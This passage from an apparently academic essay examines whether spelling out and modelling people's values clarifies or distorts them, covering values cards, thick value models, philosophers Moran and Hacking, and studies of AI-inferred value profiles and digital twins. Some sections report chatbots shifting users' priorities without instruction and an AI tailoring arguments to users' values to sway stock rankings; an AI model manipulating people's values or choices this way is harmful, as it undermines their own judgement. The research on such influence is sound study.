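The best evidence that spelling out values helps people comes from medicine, where patients often have to choose between treatments that are good in different ways. A values clarification exercise might ask a man with early prostate cancer to rate how much he minds the risk of incontinence, or the thought of leaving a tumour in place. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman et al., 2021) combined the results of 43 randomised trials of such exercises. The exercises reduced the share of patients whose choices conflicted with their values by about four percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict (feeling uncertain, uninformed or torn) by a fifth of a standard deviation.

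These effects are small, but they come from real and simulated treatment decisions, and they are in the opposite direction to the jam experiment's result. The measure of success is weaker than it looks, though, because researchers generally judge whether a choice fits a patient's values by comparing it with the values the patient has stated. An exercise that distorted those values and then led the patient to follow the distorted version would count as a success. Wilson's poster experiment would have done well by that standard, because the attitudes the women expressed in their reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with their ratings of the posters. Yet they were less happy with their choices three weeks later.

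Multicriteria decision analysis did best at matching patients' choices to their values. In this method, patients weight each consideration and a calculation shows which option fits the weights. Part of its advantage may come from telling patients which option fits. Whether patients later regret their choice would be a better test, and Witteman and colleagues recommend that future trials report it.

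### What a values card records

Values cards are a more ambitious attempt at clarification. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, developed them to give chatbots better guidance than broad principles such as "be helpful". Klingefjord and colleagues start from Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. A man choosing a restaurant where he can catch up with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a proper talk. Only the second check reflects something he cares about for its own sake.

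A card has a title, a one-line summary, and a list of things a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice. The list matters more than the title, because people who use the same word may attend to quite different things. Klingefjord and colleagues show how "honesty" can become three cards.

| Title of the card | What the person attends to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts about their own methods; the line between fact and speculation; evidence against their view |
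| Honest Exchange | Wording that someone might misread; details that do the subject justice; openings for the other person to speak |
| Embodied Authenticity | Bodily feelings of openness or constriction; chances to speak from the heart when it is risky |

A scientist with the first card might hedge a remark that someone with the third card would blurt out, yet both would get the same honesty score on a questionnaire.

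People rarely describe their values in this form, so a chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews them. It asks what they pay attention to in similar choices. If they answer with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan is meant to protect, or when they last lived by it. If nothing comes to mind, it asks about someone they admire. It then drafts a card, which the person can correct.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each person considered how ChatGPT should answer one of three awkward questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process typically took 15 minutes. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. Participants also tended to say they left with a clearer idea of what was important to them. People who opened with ideological slogans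 were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. Two comparison groups, which voted on short statements on the platform Pol.is, gave lower ratings on every question the researchers compared.

One published interview shows that the method can draw out what a person cares about and then fail to record it. A participant began by saying that the girl would be committing murder by having an abortion. Asked about her own life, she recalled that when she thought she was pregnant at college, she would have had an abortion herself. She remembered how scared she had been, and said that she hadn't considered the full outcome of her actions and now tries to think of how others would feel. A questionnaire would probably have missed this memory. But the card that GPT-4 drafted was called "Religious Adherence", and it listed situations, actions and consequences connected with religious belief, along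 with "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which she had not mentioned. It left out her fear and her concern for other people. She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith, and eventually accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her without adding the condition.

High ratings straight after the interview don't rule out losses like these. The shoppers who explained their preference for a jam they hadn't chosen would presumably also have said they felt well represented. The process also merged similar cards, leaving 85 distinct values for the 500 participants, so many people saw a card that came from someone else's interview. In a later check, 95% said the merged card represented them well, though there was no follow-up a month later. The high figure may mean that people share values more often than they realise, or that they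 readily accept a sympathetic description.

The same group has offered the interview for private use. In *Year End Bonus*, Joe, Oliver and Ellie presented a version for people reflecting on friendships, feelings or decisions at New Year. One user got a card called "Home Sanctuary Creation" and said it "really captured something that is important to me". The card's title is vague, and the remark shows only that the card felt right to the user that day, but defenders of value models have this kind of self-knowledge in mind.

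### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, whose lead authors include the three who devised the cards, builds a general argument around them and opposes two common ways of recording values. Rankings of preferences leave out people's reasons. Free text can include those reasons, but it can equally include slogans, passing moods and phrases that a chatbot suggested and the user accepted out of politeness. After a long conversation, it may be impossible to tell which recorded values were the user's own.

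The alternative is a "thick" model, which has rules about what may count as a value without prescribing which values people should have. *Full-Stack Alignment* compares such rules to a grammar and describes four kinds. A model could limit what a value may be about, as the cards do when they exclude mere means. It could count only values that people have used in a real situation. It could test whether a value holds up from several standpoints or only in one mood. Finally, it could accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, a rule based on Taylor's idea of epistemic gain.

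The last rule bears on whether articulating values clarifies or distorts them, because it gives a person something to check. In the values-card study, participants judged whether a parent who moved from instilling discipline in a child to sparking the child's curiosity had become wiser. Many agreed that the parent had, because the point of the discipline had always been a sense of achievement. They saw a move from curiosity to a healthy family life as a switch to a different concern. However, GPT-4 had written the stories about these changes to sound like gains in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people either way.

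*Full-Stack Alignment* concedes that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few exist. The rules also come from outside the person, so they raise Nguyen's worry in a new form. The paper's example of something to exclude is "acquiring wealth", as a means to other ends. That seems right for most people, but a man who grew up hungry may see a full savings account as part of living decently, and an interviewer that kept asking what the money was for could talk him out of a value he really has. The paper would reply that all methods make such assumptions, including those that claim to be neutral. Somebody has to decide which few comparisons to ask about, and that decision depends on a view of what values are. This is a fair point, and a good reason to let people see the rules and argue with them.

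### Learning a taste or having it inferred

People can avoid the trouble with reasons by never giving any, as users of Midjourney's style codes do when they simply pick pictures. Linus Lee, a researcher who builds tools for steering AI models, calls such an interface "instrumental" because the user wants the result and doesn't mind how it comes about. He contrasts it with an "intrinsic" interface, which teaches the user something as they work. Turn-by-turn directions get a driver to the station, for instance, but reading a map also teaches them the layout of the town. Lee distinguishes the two by asking whether the user would object if a button magically did the whole job.

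The button would help someone who needs a poster by Friday, but someone who wants to know what they like would learn nothing from it. Lee prefers tools that show people the styles a model has learned and let them adjust the result directly, for example by turning up "studio lighting" and turning down "noir".

Such controls may also avoid some of the harm that Wilson found. A woman who moves a slider learns what she likes by looking at the picture, and she doesn't have to defend her choice. The labels still direct her attention to the qualities the designers could name, so she may overlook one that has no slider, much as the merits of the Monet were overlooked. But she can see when the picture gets worse, whereas the women who wrote about the posters could rely only on what they had written.

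### When it helps and when it harms

Giving reasons seems to do less harm when people know the subject. Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken. Among those with fewer courses, giving reasons lowered later satisfaction from 0.21 to −0.54. Among those with more, it fell only from 0.14 to −0.02. The groups were tiny, but the pattern matches earlier research on political attitudes, in which analysing their views changed them only among people who knew little about politics. This is a problem for value models because the people most likely to want help finding out what they value are often new to the question, like a student choosing a career or someone facing a first serious illness.

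The effect of spelling out values also depends on how easily the important considerations can be put into words. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people can explain quite accurately why they like a can opener, since there are few plausible reasons and most of them are true. Treatment decisions are more like judging a can opener than judging a Monet, because doctors already describe the options in terms of pain, risk and time in hospital. That may be why clarification exercises help patients, while giving reasons misleads people when they judge jam. Moral values such as honesty are probably harder to explain than liking a can opener but easier than liking a Monet.

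The form of the question also matters. Earlier studies cited by Wilson and colleagues found that people who focused on how they felt, without trying to explain it, didn't change their attitudes in the same way. The values-card interview asks "what do you pay attention to?", which is closer to this than asking "why?". It also ties the question to a remembered choice, so the answer can be right or wrong about a particular event. But people can still invent a plausible account of their attention, just as they invent reasons.

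Further analysis may not correct the distortion. In another of Wilson's studies, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Wilson and colleagues think the old preferences returned in the poster experiment because people lived with the poster. It is therefore safer to treat a written statement of values as a draft, which its owner tries out for a few weeks and then corrects, than to put it into effect on the day of the interview.

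Researchers could test this by adapting the poster experiment. They would have some people make a values card before a real decision, such as which job to accept, and have others spend the same time on an unrelated interview. Six months later, they would ask both groups how satisfied they were with their choices, and ask the first group to pick out their own card from several similar ones. If the card-makers were more satisfied than the others and could recognise their cards, making the cards would have clarified something about their values. If they recognised their cards but regretted their choices, making the cards would have distorted their judgement, as giving reasons did in the poster experiment.

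## Do people accept a model's account of them over their own?

A values card or a chart of scores is a description of a person that a machine has partly written. The person may accept it, dispute it or start to live by it. Two philosophers give reasons to be cautious about accepting even an accurate description. Richard Moran argues that people don't usually learn their own attitudes from evidence, and Ian Hacking argues that people change when they learn how others have classified them.

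### Finding out and making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran distinguishes two stances a person can take toward their own attitudes. In the theoretical stance, they look for evidence about themselves, much as they would about anyone else. In the deliberative stance, they make up their mind. If a friend asks a man whether he expects a war, he thinks about armies and governments rather than searching his past remarks for signs of what he believes. A woman who wonders whether she values independence can review her past decisions, or she can consider what independence is worth and what she would give up for it. If she answers the second way, she also commits herself to acting on the answer and defending it.

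Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed. But when she thinks about the events, she doesn't judge that anyone betrayed her. She can report the feeling, but she knows about it only from the evidence, as her analyst does. Someone would be in a similar position if they believed a profile that rated them high on tradition but saw nothing worth keeping in their family's customs.

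Evidence about past behaviour still matters. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and then approaches a gaming table. If he ignores his history of broken resolutions, he is deceiving himself. But if he considers only that history, he treats his resolution as a weak predictor of what he will do, when keeping it is up to him. A model trained on his past bets might predict his behaviour very well, and he might use its prediction as an excuse to play.

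Moran's argument applies better to values than to tastes. People don't decide by reflection whether they like coriander, and a model that has recorded how often someone leaves it on the plate has excellent evidence of their taste. But people can ask whether honesty or independence should matter as much as it has in their life, and a record of how much it has mattered doesn't answer that question.

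### When a description changes the person

Hacking argued that describing people can change them. Unlike quarks, people often know what others call them and may act differently as a result, so the classification has to change too. In 1995 Hacking called this a "looping effect". One of his main examples is multiple personality. When a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, their patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, and doctors had come to regard a large number as a standard symptom. Charles Taylor thought that people's own words could reshape their values, but in Hacking's cases the words come from someone else.

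A man whose value profile scores him low on tradition might decide that his family's New Year dinner isn't his kind of thing and stop going. If his next questionnaire gives him an even lower score, the profile has become more accurate because he read it. Or he might resent the score and start going to every family event, so that a profile that had been right now looks wrong. In both cases, how well the profile fits him afterwards is poor evidence of how well it fitted him before. To separate the profile's original accuracy from the effect of reading it, researchers could make profiles for everyone in a study, show only half the participants their profiles, and compare the groups a year later.

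The patients in Hacking's example had doctors, clinics and television programmes to remind them of their diagnosis. Someone who reads a profile once and forgets it has no such reminders, but an assistant that uses the profile every day might provide them.

### A month of chats and a chart of values

Yun and colleagues observed people seeing an AI's description of their values for the first time. The researchers recruited twenty people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. For about a month, the participants texted Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to act like a good friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics from laundry to guilt over a PhD. They also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. A language model then read each person's chats, predicted their answers to the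 same 57 items, and gave a reason for each prediction.

In a two-hour interview, participants saw what the AI had produced. They began with a map of the topics they had discussed, which 18 of the 20 considered accurate. Next, four unlabelled AI personas answered five questions on their behalf. Two questions were about society, and three were ones the participants themselves would use to vet new friends, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6. On their own questions, the persona based on their chats averaged 4.83 and the one based on their questionnaire scores 4.62. A persona with random values averaged 3.70, and one designed to be their opposite averaged 2.27.

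Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing that one came from the questionnaire and the other from the AI. Fifteen thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and five chose the AI's. They learned which was which and read the AI's reasons only after choosing.

The AI gave the same rating as the person on 30% of items and came within one point on 64%. Rolling a die would come within one point at most half the time. Agreement varied a good deal between values, as this selection shows. The last column gives agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This measure counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

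| Value | Same rating | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Caring | 48% | 76% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Resources | 22% | 49% | 0.11 |
| Societal security | 21% | 54% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19% | 51% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38% | 75% | 0.01 |

As with the digital twins, the AI could come close to participants' own ratings without telling one person from another. On self-direction in thought, it came within a point three times in four but agreed with participants no better than chance, probably because most of them rated these items similarly. Participants might well have found such a score convincing, although it would have fitted almost anyone in the group.

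At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, while 7 agreed that it can have them. The 13 were giving an opinion about AI in general, which some may have held beforehand. How participants treated the AI's account of their values is better evidence of whether they accepted it over their own account.

### Insight or deference?

A companion paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), reports that some participants found the AI's reasons so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot. The AI may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have given in to a fluent argument.

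The five who chose the AI's chart are the best evidence for insight, because they chose before they knew that an AI had made it. One woman realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle, and that she might be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. A man thought the AI had done best on the items he found most ambiguous. These are sensible reasons to trust a month of conversation over a twenty-minute questionnaire. However, we would also expect a fifteen-to-five split if ten participants recognised their own chart and the other ten guessed. The participants also gave their reasons after choosing, and people are good at justifying choices they made for other reasons.

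In the clearest case of deference, a man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI rated it 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But people in a stable country rarely have reason to mention its stability to a friend, however much they would mind losing it. The AI had treated his silence as a lack of interest, and he seemed to accept that.

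Moran's distinction helps show what went wrong. The man could have found out whether a stable country mattered to him by imagining life without one, but he seems to have considered only how often the subject came up. Another participant had rated caring for nature 5, and the AI gave her a 2. She replied that she cared about nature a lot but wasn't doing much for it, and she thought the distinction fair. By considering both nature and her own conduct, she reached a more exact account than either number gave.

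Others disagreed with the AI. It rated one man's interest in wealth at 2, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch. He had rated it at 5 and called the AI's reasoning "super forced". It gave a woman the maximum score for wanting to avoid shame because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist. She kept her own score of 3, saying that she didn't really care what other people thought. A man who got a 5 for power over others because he enjoyed provoking the chatbot thought the score was much too high. Seeing the evidence probably helped them disagree, because they could tell when it was weak. The man who changed his mind about his country could see only that he hadn't mentioned the subject.

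Yun and colleagues call the revisions a clear instance of automation bias, which means relying on a machine without enough scrutiny. That may be true of some revisions, but changing one's mind after reading a good reason isn't a bias, and nobody knows which of the revised answers were correct. Researchers could test for deference by including some explanations for scores the AI had never inferred. If participants accepted those as readily as the real explanations, they would be deferring to the AI. If they accepted mainly the real ones, and still agreed with them a month later, they would have learned something about themselves from the AI.

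### What people will accept about themselves

Psychologists have tested whether people accept false descriptions of themselves, though the descriptions didn't come from an AI. In 1949 Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test and, a week later, what he said were their individual results. Every student received the same sketch, mostly copied from an astrology book. It told them, for example, that they tended to be critical of themselves. On average they rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5. Later experiments on this "Forer effect" found that people rate a general description more highly when they believe it was prepared specifically for them. A high rating for a model of a person's values is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate, unless people also rate a model of somebody else for comparison.

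The random persona provides a rough comparison of this kind. It scored 3.70 on participants' own questions, slightly above the middle of the scale, and some participants explained that its answers were pleasant and general enough to suit anyone. The persona based on questionnaire scores used only nineteen numbers and scored 0.92 points higher. Adding the chats raised the score by another 0.21 points, but some of that gain may come from imitating how people write, because the rating covered both what an answer said and how it sounded. The Forer effect can't easily explain the whole result, so participants recognised something of their own values.

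People may also adopt a description of themselves that they only infer. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied online advertisements that people believed an advertiser had chosen for them because of their browsing. An advertisement for a "green" product, for example, implied that the company thought they cared about the environment. In the experiments, people who received such an advertisement rated themselves as greener and became more willing to support an environmental charity. The same advertisement had less effect when people didn't think it was based on their behaviour. The label also had to be plausible given what they had done, so the advertisements seem to have strengthened a trait that people could already see in themselves. A value model has the same advantage, because it usually starts from something the person said or chose.

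In choice-blindness experiments, participants go further and accept the opposite of what they said. The researchers who switched shoppers' jams later did the same with moral opinions. In a 2012 study, 160 people filled in a survey on a clipboard with a hidden mechanism that reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that it is wrong to risk harming the innocent might now appear to have agreed that it can be permissible. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had expressed minutes earlier.

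The same group tried this with voters before Sweden's 2010 election. They secretly altered participants' answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, so that each person's total favoured the other side. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the overall result. After explaining their supposed positions, nearly half were open to voting for either coalition, a figure that includes those who had been undecided from the start.

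Some of these changes lasted. In two experiments that Strandberg and colleagues published in 2018, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and their attitudes were still closer to the false answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the answers. An interview that shows people a description of themselves and then asks them to explain why it is true could have a similar effect. In Yun and colleagues' study, the AI supplied the arguments itself and wrote them in the first person, as if the participant were speaking. It is unknown whether reading a ready-made argument changes people as much as inventing one.

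Still, choice blindness is different from believing a machine over oneself. The participants thought they were reading answers they had just written, which most people would trust over a vague memory. People would be in a similar position if they treated a value model as a record of what they said, when it is partly inferred. "You told us you care little about tradition" is harder to reject than "we guess that you care little about tradition", and the person may not remember enough to object. Keeping the original answers beside the inferences, with each clearly labelled, would make mistakes easier to catch.

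### Influence without a description

An AI can also change what people value without telling them anything about themselves. They then have no description to check, so the scrutiny that helped the man with the kebab can't protect them.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas in turn, including whether to take a better-paid job in another city. After each dilemma, participants answered one item for each of Schwartz's nineteen values. 150 of them discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

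The chats nevertheless moved people's priorities towards personal interests, such as success and freedom, and away from social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, compared with people who only read the summary, and it was similar for all three chatbots. Most of it came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. People's opinion of their chatbot didn't predict how far they moved. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading, so some of the effect may come from the extra time spent on the dilemma.

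The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI in about six minutes. Roughly a third of the gap closed because the readers had drifted in the same direction as those who had chatted, and the rest because those who had chatted moved back. One conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect on a person's values, but if someone fills in a questionnaire straight after a chat, the resulting value model may preserve a temporary shift for years.

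Nobody has followed a group long enough to learn whether repeated shifts accumulate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the team works at Anthropic or elsewhere on AI safety, and they used Claude to classify the conversations. One category was "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user lets the AI make moral judgements for them. A moderate case might involve somebody who regularly asks whether they are a good person, and a severe one somebody who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, or 150 to 1,500 of the total.

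These figures measure the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues also searched for cases in which it had visibly happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions that users regretted in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. This is weak evidence that values stay intact, because the search could only detect people who recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who had absorbed a chatbot's priorities would see no problem to mention. Satisfaction ratings won't reveal the problem either, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists the slow erosion of trust in one's own judgement among the risks that short-term ratings miss.

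The conversations also differ from a values chart in that users who asked Claude for moral verdicts most often wanted a judgement on somebody else, such as a partner they suspected of manipulating them. They asked for verdicts on their own worth less often, so the study provides little direct evidence about how often people accept an AI's account of who they are.

### Advice that quotes a person's values

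An AI can use what it knows of someone's values to persuade them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 Americans who had experience of investing. They ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that people could reasonably put in any order, and assigned the AI's ranking without regard to the participant. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and their scores on a short Schwartz questionnaire. It might say, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

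Of the half who heard the tailored arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the other half, and they moved further towards the AI's choice. They noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.4 in the other half, and said the AI had influenced them more. But they didn't rate the advice as more correct or the AI as more trustworthy. The tailoring changed how people ranked the stocks but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to buy them.

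Noticing personalisation didn't cancel its effect. It may have reduced the effect, but the experiment couldn't test this because no group received tailored arguments without being able to notice the tailoring. A plain warning that an assistant uses someone's profile is still unlikely to be enough. The most worrying result is that the AI could use the same person's values to argue for any of six rankings. Participants therefore couldn't tell from an accurate account of their values whether the advice followed from them. It would be useful to ask the AI to argue for the opposite choice from the same values, because if it can do so just as well, those values don't settle the choice.

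### Are "inauthentic value shifts" a separate problem?

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be a problem in itself if a year of such conversations changed what someone valued without anyone intending it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, think it can be. They are concerned with changes that people don't notice and that alienate them from their practical identity, roughly their sense of who they are and what they stand for. They want AI designers to take such changes into account. They are replying to a 2025 commentary by Aboodi, who argues that these shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them but are not a problem in themselves.

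A good deal of everyday experience supports Aboodi's objection. People pick up values from friends, jobs and neighbourhoods without noticing. No one has wronged a man who moves to a fishing village and finds, five years later, that he cares more about patience and less about his career. If a neighbour had deceived him into the change to get a cheap deckhand, his complaint would be about the deceit rather than the change itself.

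The compass experiment is a harder case for Aboodi. The chatbots had instructions not to promote any value, and no one had planned the direction of the shift, so it is hard to say who manipulated whom. If the shift had lasted, a nurse who used to stay late with frightened patients might now hurry home to study for a promotion. If she learned how her priorities had changed and wished they hadn't, she would have a complaint that didn't involve deceit. Aboodi could reply that her real complaint is that she has become a worse nurse, which would be just as bad if she had decided on it herself. To isolate inauthenticity, we need a case in which her new values are as good as her old ones, she has no false beliefs, and nobody steered her, but many people will feel that such a case leaves little to object to.

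The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that might identify what is left. On his view, a value is a person's own if they wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to have it. This explains why the man in the fishing village is content and the nurse isn't. But people have to reflect with the values they have now. If the nurse's priorities had changed completely, she might look back on her late evenings as a waste and approve of everything that had happened. The test works best for partial changes, when people keep enough of their old values to object to the change.

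Moran's account suggests looking more at what the person can do now than at where the value came from. If the nurse considers whether promotion is worth the evenings and concludes that it is, the value is hers, even if a chatbot first suggested it. If she has never weighed the two and can only say that this is how she is these days, she relates to her priorities as the psychoanalyst's patient relates to her feeling of betrayal. That would be a loss even if no one had manipulated her. It could also happen without AI, which gives some support to Aboodi's view.

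Aboodi also objects that concern about authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. Buijsman and colleagues had said that other cultures were at special risk because language models tend to express American values. If Aboodi is right, they were defending those cultures by appealing to an ideal that many people in them don't share. But people can object to a model shifting their values without caring about authenticity. A daughter who regards looking after her parents as a plain duty might find that a year of an assistant's advice had taught her to weigh it against her career. She could object because she thinks the duty still binds her and she had been about to neglect it, without thinking that she had lost her true self.

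## Do shared models help people understand one another?

People misread each other's values as well as their own. A woman who says little in meetings may strike one colleague as humble and another as bored. If she let them consult a model of her values, they could check their guesses before acting on them. Midjourney users already share their tastes by passing on style codes. A manager might use a colleague's digital twin to predict the colleague's objections to a draft plan.

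### Borrowing someone's taste

The simplest reason to share a model is to learn from what other people have already tried. Someone choosing a novel can ask what readers with similar tastes enjoyed. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2018), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, treated recommender algorithms as strategies a person could follow, and ran simulations on a large real dataset to see which led to good choices. Experienced people could do well by relying mostly on others who seemed similar to them. Inexperienced people did better with the mainstream option, even though tastes differed, because they couldn't reliably tell who was similar.

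For example, suppose the woman compares her ratings with those of 1,000 strangers whose tastes are unrelated to hers. If she and each stranger have rated the same five novels, about 50 of the strangers' ratings will have a correlation above 0.8 with hers by chance, assuming that ratings roughly follow a bell curve. If they have rated the same 30 novels, almost certainly no stranger's ratings will match hers that closely.

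People needed very different amounts of experience before switching to following people similar to them, depending on how mainstream their tastes were and how much others varied in similarity to them. Someone who is about equally similar to everyone gains little by choosing whom to follow.

There is good evidence that borrowed taste can improve choices, though it comes from simulations and doesn't measure understanding. A reader could enjoy every novel a stranger recommends without learning what the stranger sees in them. A friend's style code may teach her slightly more, because she can apply it to her own idea and see the friend's taste applied to a subject the friend would never have picked. She still won't learn the friend's reasons. If everyone borrows from the same few people, their tastes may also converge.

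### How well do people read each other's values?

A model that misreads someone's values may still read them more accurately than the people around that person do. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured how much people agree on the values a social media post expresses. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans, then had 1,079 others each rate 30 posts on Schwartz's nineteen values, from 0 to 6. The raters first had to pass a short course on what the values mean.

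Raters still disagreed a lot. For example, one post said that not all disabilities are visible. Every rater thought it strongly expressed concern for equality, and none thought it expressed tradition, but they were divided over humility. Some took the post as a reminder not to judge strangers too quickly.

Epstein and colleagues tried to predict which values a particular person would see in a post. They first trained GPT-4o on ratings that people had largely agreed about, then adjusted its predictions using the person's answers to 25 questions, chosen because they had divided people in a pilot study. The table shows how closely each source matched an individual's ranking of the nineteen values in a post, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

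| Source compared with the individual's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on shared ratings | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

These correlations understate agreement. If two raters each see one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that seventeen other values are absent. Comparing the rows is more informative. About 70% of the personalised model's advantage over another person came from learning what people in general see, and the rest from learning about the individual.

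The personalised model matched people's ratings better than other people's ratings did, but the other people were reporting what they saw in a post themselves, whereas the model was predicting what somebody else would see. A friend who had read the same 25 answers and tried to predict the person's ratings might have done better than the model. The study does suggest how badly people would predict one another's ratings if they assumed that others see what they see. For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post, so some raters may have been reading their own values into the posts.

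This is also a problem when colleagues share value profiles, because they have to interpret the labels. Raters differed most over humility, caring and dependability, and least over personal security, perhaps because few posts expressed it. Someone who reads that a new colleague scores high on humility may expect her to avoid praise, when she meant that she doubts her own first impressions.

### One person in several relationships

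Even if everyone understood the labels, a person may show different values to different people. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied this with 18 people, most of them young and university-educated. They supplied 79 chat logs from platforms such as WhatsApp and Discord, each covering one relationship or group. The researchers split the logs into conversations at gaps of more than two hours. For each conversation, a language model rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's original ten values, or recorded that there was no evidence. The researchers averaged these ratings into a separate profile for each relationship, giving more weight to the revealing conversations.

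To test whether the profiles differed, Koo and colleagues held back some conversations and matched each to the relationship with the most similar profile. They matched 36.8% correctly, compared with 23.0% for guessing, and the method beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants. So people show different values in different relationships, but a single conversation is a weak clue to which relationship it came from. Some of the matches may reflect topic, since people tend to talk about achievement when they chat about winning games.

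Before seeing any results, participants also answered questions about whether they showed a value more towards one person than another. When they chose one of the two people, their answer matched the system's 71.2% of the time. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each participant, so agreement about smaller ones is unknown.

One student led one group project and was an ordinary member of another. He showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, and put this down to his role. Suppose he scored 4.5 for power in the project he led and 2.5 in the other. A single profile would average these to 3.5 and mislead his teammates on both projects. Averaging Mara's film choices across settings caused the same problem.

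The single profile might still be right about what the student cares about. Koo and colleagues measured the values people show, which may differ from those they hold, and they don't regard any one relationship as more authentic than the others. One participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. Another thought that the values that stayed the same described her, while those that varied described how she treated different people. If she is right, a new colleague could learn something true about her from a general profile, but not how she would behave towards him.

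Profiles of relationships are also hard for outsiders to interpret. One man's benevolence score with a close friend had risen as the two became more formal, and he thought "our friendship would be better if we were less benevolent towards each other". In another chat, threatening religious language was a joke about *The Exorcist*. Participants could catch such mistakes by opening the conversations behind a score. A colleague could do so only if the participant shared the chats, which would also expose other people's messages.

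### Asking the model instead of the person

A digital twin can be put into situations its owner has never faced, which makes it more useful to other people than a profile, and more intrusive. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the target, whom such a model imitates, from the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it, and the interactor who deals with it. When someone builds a model to answer their own emails, they are the target, creator and operator. When a job candidate rehearses with a model of the interviewer, the interviewer is the target and may not know the model exists.

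Rehearsing with a model of the interviewer could help both sides. The candidate might find out which parts of their experience matter to the interviewer and leave out the rest. But they might also learn that the interviewer likes baseball and has been through a painful divorce, and use both to seem like a kindred spirit. People usually have to reveal something about themselves to learn such things, and they get only one attempt, whereas a candidate with a model can try as often as they like without revealing anything.

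The advantage grows with the model's accuracy. Suppose the candidate tries 20 answers on the model and picks the highest-rated one. On average, the model's rating of that answer will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with the interviewer's, the interviewer will rate the chosen answer about 0.37 standard deviations higher than a typical answer, on average. With a correlation of 0.8, the gain is about 1.5. The twins described earlier had correlations of around 0.2 with the people they modelled across many survey questions. If that is any guide, rehearsing with a twin today would give the candidate a modest advantage, but a much more accurate twin would be a serious tool for manipulation.

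Accuracy can also make a model's mistakes more damaging. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that when a crude model of someone makes an offensive remark, people blame the model, but when a usually reliable model makes the same remark, they may take it as a sign of what the person is really like. They also doubt that using public data settles the question of consent. People who publish their chess games or essays have not obviously agreed to let strangers practise on a model that imitates them.

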